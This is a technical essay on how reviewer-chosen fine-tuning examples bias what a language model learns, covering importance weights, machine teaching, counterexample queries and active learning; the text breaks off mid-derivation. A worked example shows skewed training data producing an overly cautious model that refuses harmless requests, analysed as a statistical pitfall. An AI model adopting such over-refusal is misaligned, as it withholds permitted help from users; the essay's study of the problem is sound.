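# Training a model on examples its reviewers choose: machine teaching, selection bias and active-learning corrections

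## How choosing examples changes what a model learns

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a user's prompt, with a label, which is the answer the trainers want. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a language model when to refuse a request, for instance, or to fix faults found in testing. Many of the examples come from people who probe the model, meaning they try inputs to find where it fails. They then label what they found and train the model on it. A reviewer is a person who does this, or an automated system that people direct to do it.

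AI developers currently use this practice. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning about the company's refusal policy, training on a mix of synthetic and production data, and using the model itself to apply adversarial attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against an automated attacker that searches for malicious instructions the model will follow.

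Examples that reviewers choose are not a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. Two bodies of theory deal with chosen examples. Machine teaching studies how a teacher who knows the right answer should pick examples for a given learner. In active learning, the learning algorithm picks the examples that a person labels, and researchers have worked out weights that correct the resulting distortion. Whether these weights also work when a reviewer looks for failures depends on conditions that are easy to overlook.

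### Loss and the deployment distribution

A loss function scores one answer against its label. The simplest version gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training improves the model in small steps, so it normally uses a smoother score that also measures how far a wrong answer is from the right one.

The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs the model meets in real use. What a developer would like to make small is the average loss over that mix:

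R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from the deployment distribution.

Here x is the input, y the label, h the model and ℓ the loss. Nobody can compute R, because nobody holds the whole distribution. Training therefore reduces the average loss over the n examples in hand. As Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, set out, this substitute has the right expected value when the examples are independent random draws from the distribution that matters. (That holds for a model fixed in advance. Once a model has trained on the examples, its loss on them tends to look too good, which is the separate problem of overfitting.)

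If somebody picked the examples, the two averages can differ even for a model that never trained on those examples, and this difference is the sampling bias.

### Three ways of getting examples

Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, use a toy problem to compare ways of getting examples. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Numbers at or above a hidden threshold are labelled positive and the rest negative, and the learner must find the threshold.

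Random draws narrow the threshold to the gap between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. After n draws that gap is about 1/n wide, so reducing the error to 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels. An active learner gets the label at the midpoint, discards the half that cannot contain the threshold, and repeats, which reaches the same error with about ten labels. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs only two examples at any precision. For an error of 0.001, they must be on opposite sides of the threshold and at most 0.001 apart.

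A reviewer resembles the teacher in machine teaching. They know the right answer to each prompt they review, and they decide what goes into the training set. But they have no complete description of the target, and they learn where the model is weak only by probing it. Zhu and colleagues allow for a similar case, in which a teacher who is unsure how the learner works can teach a few items, ask for a prediction on a new one, revise their picture of the learner and continue. The learning algorithm typically processes the examples as if they were independent random draws, even though the reviewer chose them.

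The teacher's two examples fix the threshold but contain no information about frequencies, since half of them are positive whatever the true share of positives is. This is harmless in the toy problem because a single threshold classifies every input correctly. Frequencies matter when no model the learner can choose gets everything right. Training must then accept some errors to avoid others, and the mix of examples determines how much each error counts. The standard example is fitting a straight line to curved data. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, fitted a line to actively chosen points, which over-represented unusual parts of the data, and it differed visibly from the best line for the whole population.

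### Ten thousand prompts

Suppose a model receives 10,000 prompts in deployment, 9,500 ordinary and 500 tricky. A reviewer picks 100 for labelling, most of them tricky.

| | Ordinary | Tricky | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in deployment | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Share the model fails on | 2% | 40% | 3.9% |
| Failures in deployment | 190 | 200 | 390 |
| Prompts the reviewer picks | 20 | 80 | 100 |
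| Expected failures among the picks | 0.4 | 32 | 32.4 |
| Importance weight | 4.75 | 0.0625 | |

The true failure rate is 3.9%, but the reviewer sees a rate of about 32%. As a measurement, the higher rate need not mislead anyone who knows how the prompts were chosen. For example, OpenAI publishes scores on tests built around cases its earlier models handled badly, with the warning that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic".

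Training comes with no such warning. Suppose fine-tuning can either leave the model as it is or make it more cautious, so that it fails on only 10% of tricky prompts but on 6% of ordinary ones, perhaps by refusing harmless requests. The cautious model fails more often in deployment (6.2% against 3.9%) but far less often on the reviewer's 100 prompts (9.2% against 32.4%). Training that minimises the average loss on those prompts will therefore produce the cautious model.

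That might be the right choice if failures on tricky prompts do more harm. In this example, the suspicious model is better once a tricky failure counts for more than about two and a half ordinary ones. But the reviewer's mix has already set this ratio, by accident, at 76.

An importance weight removes the accident. It is an example's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the chosen data. Ordinary prompts make up 95% of deployment and 20% of the picks, so each gets a weight of 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. Tricky prompts get 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625. The weighted failure rate is then

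(0.4 × 4.75 + 32 × 0.0625) / 100 = (1.9 + 2.0) / 100 = 3.9%.

Applying the same weights to the losses during training gives the suspicious model an expected score of 6.2% and restores the right order. Owen's *Monte Carlo* (2018), a set of lectures on estimation by random sampling, describes the general method, which is to take more samples from the important region and then correct for the distortion this causes.

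A single correction factor for the whole sample is a poor substitute for importance weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a fairness test on prompts chosen to be about ten times harder than normal traffic, and divides the result by 10. In the example, the equivalent divisor would be 32.4/3.9, or about 8.3. For the suspicious model, this gives an estimate of 1.1%, but the true value is 6.2%, because the divisor was calculated for the model before fine-tuning. Importance weights depend on the prompts, so they remain valid when the model changes.

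### What the weights cost

The corrected estimate is right on average, but it is much noisier than the number 100 suggests. Owen gives a short derivation of how much noisier. Let each result Yᵢ vary independently with the same variance σ². The plain average of n random results has variance σ²/n. A weighted average, ΣwᵢYᵢ / Σwᵢ, has variance

σ² × Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)².

Setting this equal to σ²/nₑ and solving gives the effective sample size, the number of random draws that would be equally precise:

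nₑ = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

In the example, the weights add up to 20 × 4.75 + 80 × 0.0625 = 100. Their squares add up to 20 × 22.5625 + 80 × 0.0039, which is about 451.6, so nₑ = 10,000/451.6, or about 22. The 20 ordinary prompts carry 95% of the total weight, leaving 5% for the 80 tricky ones.

The weighted estimate averages 3.9% over many repetitions, but a single estimate is almost never close to that. Two times in three, none of the 20 ordinary prompts produces a failure, and the estimate is near 2%. If one of them does, the estimate jumps to about 6.75%. This variation hides the 2.3-point difference between the original model and the suspicious one, so weighted training on these 100 prompts could still easily pick the wrong model.

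Worse cases are easy to construct. Owen simulates a ten-task software project to estimate the chance of a very long overrun, and first tries making every task four times as long. The 10,000 simulated projects have an effective sample size of only 4.9, because one of them has 43% of the weight.

The figure of 22 is only a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, correctly object that the formula uses only the weights and ignores the quantity being estimated. Ordinary prompts nearly always succeed, so their results vary less than those of a random mixture. When the variance is calculated directly, the reviewer's 100 prompts give an estimate as precise as one from about 42 random prompts. The formula also cannot give a figure higher than the actual number of examples, although a well-chosen sample can be more precise than a random sample of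 the same size. With 84 ordinary and 16 tricky prompts, the weighted estimate is as precise as one from about 151 random draws, but the formula gives 92. Over-sampling the tricky prompts was therefore a sound way to estimate the overall failure rate, but the reviewer chose too many of them. Having 80 tricky prompts out of 100 is excellent for estimating the failure rate on tricky prompts alone, since random sampling would need about 1,600 prompts to supply as many.

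Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, use the effective sample size to bound how far a model's true average loss can exceed its weighted loss on the training examples. The bound holds for any model the algorithm might return and scales as one over the square root of the effective share of the sample. A share of 22% makes it about 2.1 times looser than it would be for the same number of random draws. This is a worst-case bound, so actual training may go better.

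They also prove that describing inputs by more features never raises the effective sample size. Suppose 10% of deployment prompts in both groups are long, while half of the reviewer's picks are. Correcting for length as well lowers the effective sample size from 22 to between 13 and 14. Real prompts differ in far more than two respects. Only differences associated with a difference in loss need correcting, but somebody has to know which those are.

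Flattening the weights can restore some stability. Kimura and Hino describe a method that raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weights in the example become 2.18 and 0.25, the effective sample size rises to about 40, and the estimated failure rate rises to 14%.

### What the correction relied on

The example assumed known selection probabilities. A selection rule determines which examples enter the training set, and a selection probability is the chance that the rule picks a given example. That chance was 20 in 9,500 for an ordinary prompt and 80 in 500 for a tricky one. In *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) write an example's importance weight as the overall chance of selection divided by that example's chance. This gives 1%/0.21% = 4.75 for ordinary prompts and 1%/16% = 0.0625 for tricky ones, as before.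 The researchers prove that with exact weights the expected weighted loss equals the true average loss.

The calculation may not be exact, because it assumed the reviewer picked at random within each group, and a person might not. If the 20 ordinary prompts were ones that had looked suspicious, and the model failed on 10% of them, the weighted estimate would be 11.5%. The error is large because these prompts have large weights.

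The correction also needs coverage, meaning that every kind of input met in deployment must have some chance of being chosen. If a reviewer picks only tricky prompts, the 190 ordinary failures never enter the data, so no weighting can account for them. Farquhar and colleagues show that their weighted estimates then fall short by exactly the contribution of the inputs that the selection rule ignored. In the example, the estimate would be 2.0% instead of 3.9%.

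Owen's lectures describe a simple safeguard: draw a fixed share of the sample straight from the target distribution. If that share is one tenth, no weight can exceed 10. Replaying real traffic takes this further by drawing the whole sample from real use. Before a release, OpenAI takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's last response and has the new model write another, to estimate how often failures will occur. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* presents the method as an answer to worries about coverage and unrepresentative tests. The method covers what recent users did, and future users may behave differently.

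Finally, the reviewer chose prompts by whether they were ordinary or tricky, not by how the model answered them. Kimura and Hino formally require that, given the input, the chance of selection not depend on the label. Selecting prompts by outcome breaks this requirement. If a reviewer keeps only the prompts the model failed on, the failure rate is 100% in both groups, and no weighting will change it.

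A reviewer looking for failures tries prompts where they expect the model to be weak. Prompts the model handled well are of little use to them, so they may not count the ones they passed over. Which of the conditions hold in that case, and what can still be corrected when one fails?

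## Theory of teachers who know the answer: teaching sets and counterexamples

Machine teaching theory starts with a very favourable case, in which the teacher knows the right answer to every input, can put any example into the training set, and wants the learner to end up with one particular model. That model is called the target, and each model the learner could end up with is called a hypothesis. An example helps by ruling out wrong hypotheses, so the quantity of interest is the number of examples needed to rule out all of them.

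### Teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, assume very little about the learner. It may return any hypothesis in its class that fits every example it has received, which makes it a consistent learner. To be sure of the result, the teacher must provide a teaching set that only the target fits. The teaching dimension of a class C is the size of the smallest such set for the target that needs the most examples:

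TD(C) = max over c in C of min { |T| : c is the only hypothesis in C that fits T }.

A teaching set has to work for every consistent learner so that the teacher and learner can't cheat by agreeing on a code. Without this requirement, they could let the fifth input stand for the fifth hypothesis, whatever the input's label, and one example would be enough to teach any hypothesis.

*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) illustrates the definition with the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and a learner that must find a threshold. To teach a threshold of 9, the teacher shows 8 as a negative and 9 as a positive. If the numbers are all positive or all negative, one example is enough. The teaching dimension of this class is therefore 2.

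Some classes that look just as simple are much harder to teach. Goldman and Kearns describe one in which a single hypothesis labels every input positive, and each of the others labels exactly one input negative. Suppose the inputs are 10,000 prompts and "positive" means that the model should answer. One example is enough to teach any particular exception, but teaching that there are no exceptions takes all 10,000, because any prompt the teacher leaves out could still be an exception. Without the no-exceptions hypothesis, the teaching dimension of the class falls from 10,000 to 1. A reviewer who wants a model to follow a rule without exceptions therefore has the harder task, unless the learner is biased toward simple rules, which Goldman and Kearns deliberately do not assume.

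Finding the smallest teaching set is a covering problem. Each example rules out some wrong hypotheses, and the teacher needs examples that together rule out all of them. This problem is NP-hard in general, so a fast method that always finds the smallest set probably doesn't exist. Repeatedly choosing the example that rules out the most remaining hypotheses produces a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. The smallest set doesn't depend on how often an input occurs in deployment, and showing the same example twice rules out nothing new.

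### Teaching a particular learner

Most learning algorithms prefer some of the hypotheses that fit their training examples over others. This preference matters when the threshold can be any real number, because infinitely many thresholds then fit any finite set of examples and the classic teaching dimension is infinite. Liu and Zhu point out that two examples are still enough to teach a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. If the two examples are equally far from the target threshold, the machine learns it exactly.

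Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, therefore made the learner part of the problem. In the general form that Zhu and colleagues later gave it, the optimisation has two levels:

minimise over D: TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η × TeachingCost(D),

where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D).

D is the teaching set, θ̂ is the model that the learner produces from it, and η is the weight the teacher gives to the teaching cost. The lower line is ordinary training. The upper line is the teacher's problem, and the teacher can influence θ̂ only by changing D. Teaching risk can be the distance between θ̂ and a known target, or the error of θ̂ on an evaluation set. The error suits reviewers better, since they can recognise a right answer but could not write down the target model's parameters.

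In the earlier threshold problem, reaching an error of 0.001 took about 1,000 random labels, ten active queries or two examples chosen by a teacher. If the target is 0.5, the teacher can show a negative example at 0.4995 and a positive one at 0.5005, and every threshold that fits both is within 0.0005 of the target. The active learner needs ten labels because it has to find the threshold, which the teacher already knows.

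The cost term can change which set is best. Zhu considers a learner that has trouble telling similar inputs apart, so that two examples at a distance ε from each other cost c/ε to teach. The learner's remaining uncertainty contributes log ε, and the teacher minimises

log ε + c/ε.

The derivative, 1/ε − c/ε², is zero at ε = c, so the best pair is a distance c apart. Without this penalty, the teacher would move the two examples closer together without limit. Zhu also gives a case in which the penalty for using examples outweighs their benefit, so the best teaching set is empty.

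### Why a teaching set needs no weights

A teaching set can be excellent training data and still be useless for measuring a model's error. A model with its threshold at 0.502 misclassifies 0.2% of all inputs, and one with its threshold at 0.9 misclassifies 40%. On the teaching pair at 0.4995 and 0.5005, both models get the negative example right and the positive one wrong, so both have an average loss of 0.5. Every threshold scores either 0 or 0.5 on this pair. The average loss on a teaching set does not estimate a model's error on any wider set of inputs, because the teacher chose the examples instead of sampling them from a distribution.

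Importance weights cannot correct this. They depend on selection probabilities, and this teacher always picks the same two inputs and never any others, so coverage fails for all but those two. Reweighting the two examples would also have no effect, because a consistent learner must fit both, and multiplying the loss on one of them by 5 or by 0.2 does not change which hypotheses have zero loss.

All this depends on some hypothesis getting everything right, and neither of the two available models did in the earlier example of the 10,000 prompts. No set of truthful examples there rules out every model except the better one, because the better one also makes mistakes. The teacher would have to work out how many examples of each kind make training produce the right compromise, which amounts to importance weighting. The teaching risk in the two-level problem then depends on deployment frequencies.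 If the teacher measures that risk as error on an evaluation set, the evaluation set has to be a random or correctly weighted sample of deployment, even though the teaching set is neither.

### Teachers who misjudge the learner

Suppose the pair at 0.4995 and 0.5005 goes to a learner that always returns the smallest interval of positive inputs that fits the examples. Goldman and Kearns discuss such learners, which choose the most specific hypothesis available, and Natarajan had studied them earlier. With one positive example, the smallest interval is the single point 0.5005. The learner labels everything else negative, including nearly all of the upper half of the line, so its error is close to one half. Its training loss is zero, as it would be if the teaching had worked.

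Adding a positive example at 1 corrects the error, since the smallest interval then runs from 0.5005 to 1. For a learner that may return any interval that fits, Goldman and Kearns prove that a teacher needs up to four examples: a positive at each end and a negative just outside each end. Their general result for boxes in d dimensions is 2 + 2d examples. The teacher's two examples were therefore enough only for the kind of learner the teacher assumed.

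A random sample would have worked for both learners, but with 500 times as many examples as the teaching set. Of 1,000 random examples, about 500 are positive, and the smallest interval around them misses about 0.001 at each end, so the interval learner's error is about 0.002. The threshold learner also does well on the same data.

A learner can also have the right kind of hypothesis and still draw the wrong conclusion. Zhu and colleagues describe a teacher trying to teach the line y = x to ridge regression, a method that fits a slope while penalising large slopes. From a single example (x, y), this learner computes a slope of xy/(x² + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The teacher believes λ is 1 and compensates by showing the point (1, 2), which is not on the target line but gives a slope of 2/(1 + 1) = 1. If λ is really 2, the learner computes a slope of 2/3 instead.

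Giving this example an importance weight of one half would do the same harm, since halving the loss has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Weighting can therefore spoil a teaching set designed for unweighted training. A large set of correct data is again more robust. With 100 copies of the correct point (1, 1), the slope is 100/101 or 100/102 depending on the penalty, so the teacher's assumption about the penalty hardly matters.

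When the teacher does know the learner, the teaching sets can be very small. Liu and Zhu calculated teaching dimensions for linear learners, which combine the input and the parameters only through a weighted sum. Without a constant term, ridge regression needs one example. A support vector machine needs λ‖θ*‖² examples, rounded up, to learn the exact parameters θ*, but only one to learn the right decision boundary. With a constant term, two examples are enough to teach the boundary. None of these numbers depends on how many features the inputs have. However, the results hold only if the teacher can construct any input, and they do not extend to neural networks with hidden layers, which combine inputs and parameters in a more complicated way.

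Trials with human students offer some evidence of what happens when a teacher's model of the learner is wrong. Zhu (2018), in *Machine Teaching and its Applications*, reports that researchers chose the best training items for a mathematical model of human learning, then gave them to students. In one trial, students reached 72.5% test accuracy with the chosen items and 69.8% with random items. In another, they reached 69.3% with the chosen items, 67.2% with random items, and 71.2% with a set selected only to cover the range of possible items. Zhu notes that the researchers were revising their model of the learner. A difference of two percentage points in one trial is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that spreading the examples out protects against errors about the learner.

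Reviewers who fine-tune a large language model know the training algorithm, but they cannot predict what the model will learn from 50 new examples. In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) study a teacher in a similar position, who does not know the learner's hypothesis class. They prove that without interacting with the learner, this teacher can do no better than provide random examples. With interaction, the teacher can efficiently find a teaching set close in size to the best one. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) study a related case, where the teacher and the learner represent the inputs differently. Their teacher gives the learner exams to estimate its current state, and provably speeds up learning compared with ordinary training. Both results favour probing the model, since the reviewer's advantage over random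 data comes from seeing what the model currently gets wrong.

### Equivalence queries

The classic theory of learning from such mistakes predates the teaching dimension. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, distinguishes several kinds of query that a learning algorithm can put to an oracle, an idealised source of correct answers. In a membership query, the learner requests the label of one input, as in active learning. In an equivalence query, it submits a whole hypothesis, and the oracle either confirms that the hypothesis is exactly right or returns a counterexample, an input on which the hypothesis and the target differ. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) applies both kinds of query to AI reasoning agents, with an equivalence oracle that can return several counterexamples at once.

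Angluin lets the oracle return any counterexample and requires the learner to succeed even with the least helpful ones, which can make learning very slow. Suppose a model should refuse exactly one of 10,000 prompts, and each hypothesis names one prompt to refuse. A wrong hypothesis refuses a harmless prompt and answers the harmful one, so the oracle can return either prompt as a counterexample. If it always returns the harmless one, each query rules out only one hypothesis, and the learner may need 9,999 queries.

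Angluin describes a solution in which the learner submits the majority vote of all remaining hypotheses, even if that vote is not in the class. Every counterexample then rules out at least half of them, so 14 queries are enough for 10,000 hypotheses. Fine-tuning does not allow this, because it produces one model with a fixed architecture. Partly for this reason, *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) requires the learner to stay within its class. The paper presents equivalence queries as a model of how developers deploy a system, receive complaints about particular outputs and update it.

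They propose a less adversarial source of counterexamples. If the oracle picks at random between the two mistakes in the refusal example, it returns the harmful prompt half the time, and the learner needs two counterexamples on average. They call a source symmetric if swapping the hypothesis and the target would not change how it chooses counterexamples. On any input where the current hypothesis and the target disagree, each remaining hypothesis agrees with at most one of them, so the two groups of agreeing hypotheses cannot both contain more than half of the total. With a symmetric source, the learner can therefore randomise its choice of hypothesis so that, with probability at least one half, the counterexample rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses.

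The number of rounds therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Braverman and colleagues sharpen this to the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes a worst-case sequence of inputs can force on the best possible learner. The result covers only finite classes.

Many reviewers report only one kind of mistake. A reviewer who reports only needless refusals behaves exactly like the least helpful oracle in the refusal example. A reviewer who reports only harmful answers would reveal the one harmful prompt immediately, but would be unhelpful if the task were to find the single prompt that the model should answer. Braverman and colleagues give no bound for such reviewers, and the refusal example shows that no good bound can hold for every class.

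The same work also considers users who flag an answer as wrong without supplying the right one. If there are k possible answers and the Littlestone dimension is d, the number of rounds can rise from the order of d to the order of d × k × log k. For a yes-or-no decision, the two kinds of feedback are equivalent, because knowing which answer is wrong reveals the right one. For free text, k is enormous, which is a strong reason to have reviewers write the correct answer.

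A cooperative reviewer could choose the most instructive mistake to show the learner. *Teaching via Best-Case Counterexamples in the Learning-with-Equivalence-Queries Paradigm* (Kumar, Chen and Singla, 2021) defines a teaching dimension for this situation, in which the learner submits hypotheses and an optimal teacher picks the counterexamples.

### The SEARCH oracle

A counterexample to a single model may contain very little information. If the true interval runs from 0.2 to 0.6 and the model's interval stops at 0.599, the input 0.5995 is a valid counterexample, but correcting it barely changes the model. In *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) wanted an oracle that finds mistakes far from the boundary, the way a person spots obvious hate speech that a filter missed. Their SEARCH oracle is the closest formal model of a reviewer who probes for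 failures.

SEARCH receives a version space, the set of hypotheses still under consideration. It returns a labelled example that every hypothesis in the set gets wrong, or reports that no such example exists. It could not return the mistake at 0.5995 if the version space still contained intervals that end at 0.6. Ordinary labelling can settle such cases, so Beygelzimer and colleagues pair SEARCH with a LABEL oracle, which gives the label of one input that the algorithm chooses. They expect a search to take more effort than a label, so they try to use SEARCH sparingly.

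Rare categories show the benefit most clearly. Suppose the positive inputs form an interval on the line from 0 to 1, and the learner may have an error of at most ε. If the interval is only slightly wider than ε, nearly every label is negative, and the learner finds out only that the interval is somewhere else. Any method that uses labels alone needs on the order of 1/ε of them in the worst case. If somebody supplies one positive example, the learner can locate each end by repeated halving, which takes on the order of log(1/ε) labels. For ε = 0.001, this reduces the number of labels from around 1,000 to about 20.

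*Active Learning of Classifiers with Label and Seed Queries* (Bressan, Lattanzi and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar result for inputs with many features. In a seed query, the learner specifies a set of inputs and a category, and the oracle returns any member of the set that belongs to the category or reports that there is none. Two seed queries can replace one equivalence query. When a clear gap separates two categories, the number of label queries needed without seed queries can grow exponentially with the number of features, m. Using both label and seed queries reduces this to the order of m² log n label queries for n inputs, plus far fewer seed queries.

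### LARCH step by step

Beygelzimer and colleagues call their basic algorithm LARCH, from LABEL and SEARCH. It works with a sequence of hypothesis classes in which each class contains the one before and allows more complicated models. In the interval problem, class 0 contains only the model that labels everything negative, class 1 adds single intervals, class 2 adds pairs of intervals, and so on. LARCH begins with class 0, no labelled examples and an error tolerance of 1. It then repeats these steps:

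1. Call SEARCH on all hypotheses in the current class that fit every labelled example so far.
2. If SEARCH finds nothing and the tolerance is already at or below ε, stop and return any of these hypotheses. If the tolerance is still above ε, halve it.
3. If SEARCH returns a counterexample, add it to the labelled examples and move to the simplest class that can fit them all.
4. Draw unlabelled inputs from the deployment distribution. Request a label only where the remaining hypotheses disagree, and continue until their error in the region of disagreement is within the tolerance.

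Suppose the positives are between 0.1 and 0.2 and between 0.6 and 0.7. The first search must return a positive example, perhaps 0.15, because the only hypothesis in class 0 labels everything negative. LARCH moves to single intervals that contain 0.15 and starts labelling. At some point every remaining interval may end near 0.2, and a search can then return 0.65 as a mistake that all of them make. No single interval fits both positives and the negatives between them, so LARCH moves to pairs of intervals. Each counterexample is a proof that the current class is too simple. (A random label can also supply this proof. In that case no hypothesis is left in the class, and SEARCH may return any example.)

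The final model's error is at most ε because the model can err only where the remaining hypotheses disagree, and the random draws in step 4 keep the error there below ε. If it erred where they all agree, every remaining hypothesis would make the same mistake, and SEARCH has just found no such mistake.

If the target belongs to class k*, LARCH needs at most about k* + log₂(1/ε) searches, which is 12 for two intervals and an error of 0.001. The number of labels grows, apart from smaller logarithmic factors, as

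(k* + log(1/ε)) × θ × d × log²(1/ε).

Here d is the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of how many different labellings it can produce, and θ is the disagreement coefficient. To calculate θ, take all hypotheses that differ from a given one on at most a share r of inputs, find the share of inputs on which at least two of them disagree, and divide by r. θ is the largest such ratio. Intervals shorter than r differ little from one another, but together they cover the whole line, so the ratio is about 1/r. If every interval must contain 0.15, those that differ from a given interval by at most r can disagree only within a distance r of its ends, so θ is at most 4. One positive example therefore removes the factor of 1/ε.

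Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a refined algorithm, SEABEL, which searches more readily. For a union of k* intervals, it makes slightly more searches but reduces the number of labels by a factor of about k*.

### Noisy labels

So far we have assumed that some hypothesis has zero error. When even the best one has an error of ν, the labels will sometimes contradict it, and LARCH could end up discarding every hypothesis. A variant called A-LARCH keeps the hypotheses that the labels have not statistically ruled out, and estimates the lowest achievable error as it runs. It reaches an error of ν + ε with about as many searches as SEABEL, but the number of labels is multiplied by a factor of 1 + ν²/ε². With ν = 3.9%, the failure rate of the original model in the 10,000-prompt example, this factor is 16 for ε = 1% and more than 1,500 for ε = 0.1%. Good counterexamples still help to find the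 right class of models, but measuring small differences between imperfect models still takes many labels.

Another version, AA-LARCH, accounts for the cost of searching. If one search costs as much as τ labels, the algorithm normally requests τ labels before it searches, so it spends roughly the same on labels and searches. The user does not have to fix ε in advance and can stop when the budget runs out. For the same budget, AA-LARCH's excess error is at most about twice that of A-LARCH.

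### Whether a reviewer can do what SEARCH does

SEARCH must return the label that the best available predictor would give. Beygelzimer and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that the person chooses what to report. An editor who reports an obvious example of hate speech will almost certainly label it as the best predictor would. This defence is persuasive for clear cases, if the sequence of classes eventually contains a model that handles them. It is weaker for borderline content, where two reviewers may disagree and the most probable label is not obvious to either.

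The assumption also fails when the best available model makes clear mistakes. In the 10,000-prompt example, the original model was better overall than the cautious one, although it failed more often on tricky prompts. LARCH and its variants require every later hypothesis to fit each counterexample. If a reviewer correctly labels one of the original model's failures, and the cautious model gets that prompt right, the label would eliminate the better model and leave the worse one. To meet the assumption, the reviewer would have to mislabel the prompt or not report it. A richer class that includes a model good at both kinds of prompt removes the conflict, but this helps only if fine-tuning can find that model.

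SEARCH also examines a whole version space, whereas a reviewer usually probes one model. A failure the reviewer finds may be peculiar to that model, in which case a few ordinary labels would have removed it with less effort. Reviewers could come closer to SEARCH by probing several models trained on the same data and reporting the mistakes that all the models make. This would still be a rough substitute, because a few models cannot represent every hypothesis that fits the data.

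The most doubtful assumption is that when a search finds no shared mistake, none exists. Half of LARCH's guarantee depends on it. A reviewer may find nothing only because they ran out of time or ideas. If the shared mistakes they missed make up a share q of deployment, the bound on the final error is ε + q, and the search gives no estimate of q. A reviewer who tries only tricky prompts can fix all the failures among them and report that the model is clean, while the 190 failures on ordinary prompts, 1.9% of deployment, remain.

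Angluin saw the same difficulty with equivalence queries and suggested that it may be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer them correctly. She instead proposed drawing random inputs from the relevant distribution, having the expert label them, and accepting the hypothesis if it gets all of them right. A hypothesis with an error above ε passes q independent draws with probability at most (1 − ε)^q. To keep the total risk of a wrong acceptance below δ over many rounds, one can allow the i-th test a risk of δ/2ⁱ, which requires about (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)/ε draws. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 5%, the first test takes about 3,700 random inputs and the tenth about 9,900.

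Random testing is informative even when it turns up a failure. Braverman and colleagues observe that if the first counterexample appears only after n random draws, the model's error is probably on the order of 1/n. The number of prompts a reviewer tries before finding a failure doesn't support the same estimate, because it depends on the reviewer's skill as well as on the model. A clever reviewer may need only five attempts to break a model that fails once in a million ordinary uses.

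Ordinary fine-tuning also handles the data differently from these algorithms. LARCH uses counterexamples to discard hypotheses and random draws from deployment to bound the remaining error. A-LARCH also keeps its counterexamples separate from the labelled data it uses to estimate error. Choosing counterexamples because the model failed on them therefore does not distort these estimates. Fine-tuning usually combines the reviewer's counterexamples with any other examples in one training set and minimises the average loss, so each counterexample also counts as evidence of how common such inputs are.

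## Theory of active-learning corrections when selection probabilities are known

An active learner, like a model fine-tuned on a reviewer's counterexamples, trains on a mix of inputs that differs from the mix in deployment. But an algorithm that picks its examples by a random draw can record each example's chance of being picked, so it can compute the importance weights instead of estimating them.

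### A group that the learner overlooks

Many active learners start with a few random labels and fit a model to them. They then repeatedly request the label of the input nearest the model's boundary, where the model is least certain. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, show how this can fail when the inputs are numbers on a line and the learner has to choose a threshold. Their inputs form four groups. From left to right:

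- 45% of inputs, all negative
- 5%, all positive
- 5%, negative in the left half and positive in the right half
- 45%, all positive

No threshold classifies every input correctly. The best one is just to the left of the second group and misclassifies only the negative half of the third group, which is 2.5% of all inputs.

The first few random labels will probably come from the two large groups. With ten labels, the chance of missing the second group is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In that case the learner puts its threshold about midway between the large groups, which is inside the third group. It requests all its later labels there and eventually finds the exact point where negatives give way to positives. That threshold misclassifies the whole second group, so its error is 5%, double the minimum, "even with infinitely many labels".

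Nothing in the training data reveals the mistake. The final threshold fits every label the learner has bought, so its training loss is zero.

One remedy is a learner that, like LARCH, requests a label wherever the plausible thresholds disagree. Dasgupta explains in *Two faces of active learning* that this learner will not miss the second group, because thresholds on both sides of that group remain plausible until some of its labels arrive. But Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* that tracking all plausible models appears intractable for neural networks. The method is also brittle, since a single error can permanently eliminate the best model.

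### Labelling by coin flip

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, correct the bias with weights instead. Inputs arrive one at a time from the deployment distribution, and for each input xₜ the algorithm does the following:

1. Set a probability pₜ, using xₜ and everything seen so far.
2. Flip a coin that comes up heads with probability pₜ.
3. On heads, request the label yₜ and store the example with weight 1/pₜ. On tails, move on.
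4. Choose the model with the lowest weighted loss on the stored examples.

Write bₜ = 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and ℓₜ for the loss of a model h on the t-th input. After T inputs, the weighted estimate of the model's true average loss R(h) is

R̂(h) = (1/T) × Σ (bₜ/pₜ) × ℓₜ.

The proof that this is unbiased takes two lines. First average over the coin, then over the inputs:

E[(bₜ/pₜ) × ℓₜ | xₜ, yₜ, past] = (pₜ/pₜ) × ℓₜ = ℓₜ

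E[R̂(h)] = (1/T) × Σ E[ℓₜ] = R(h)

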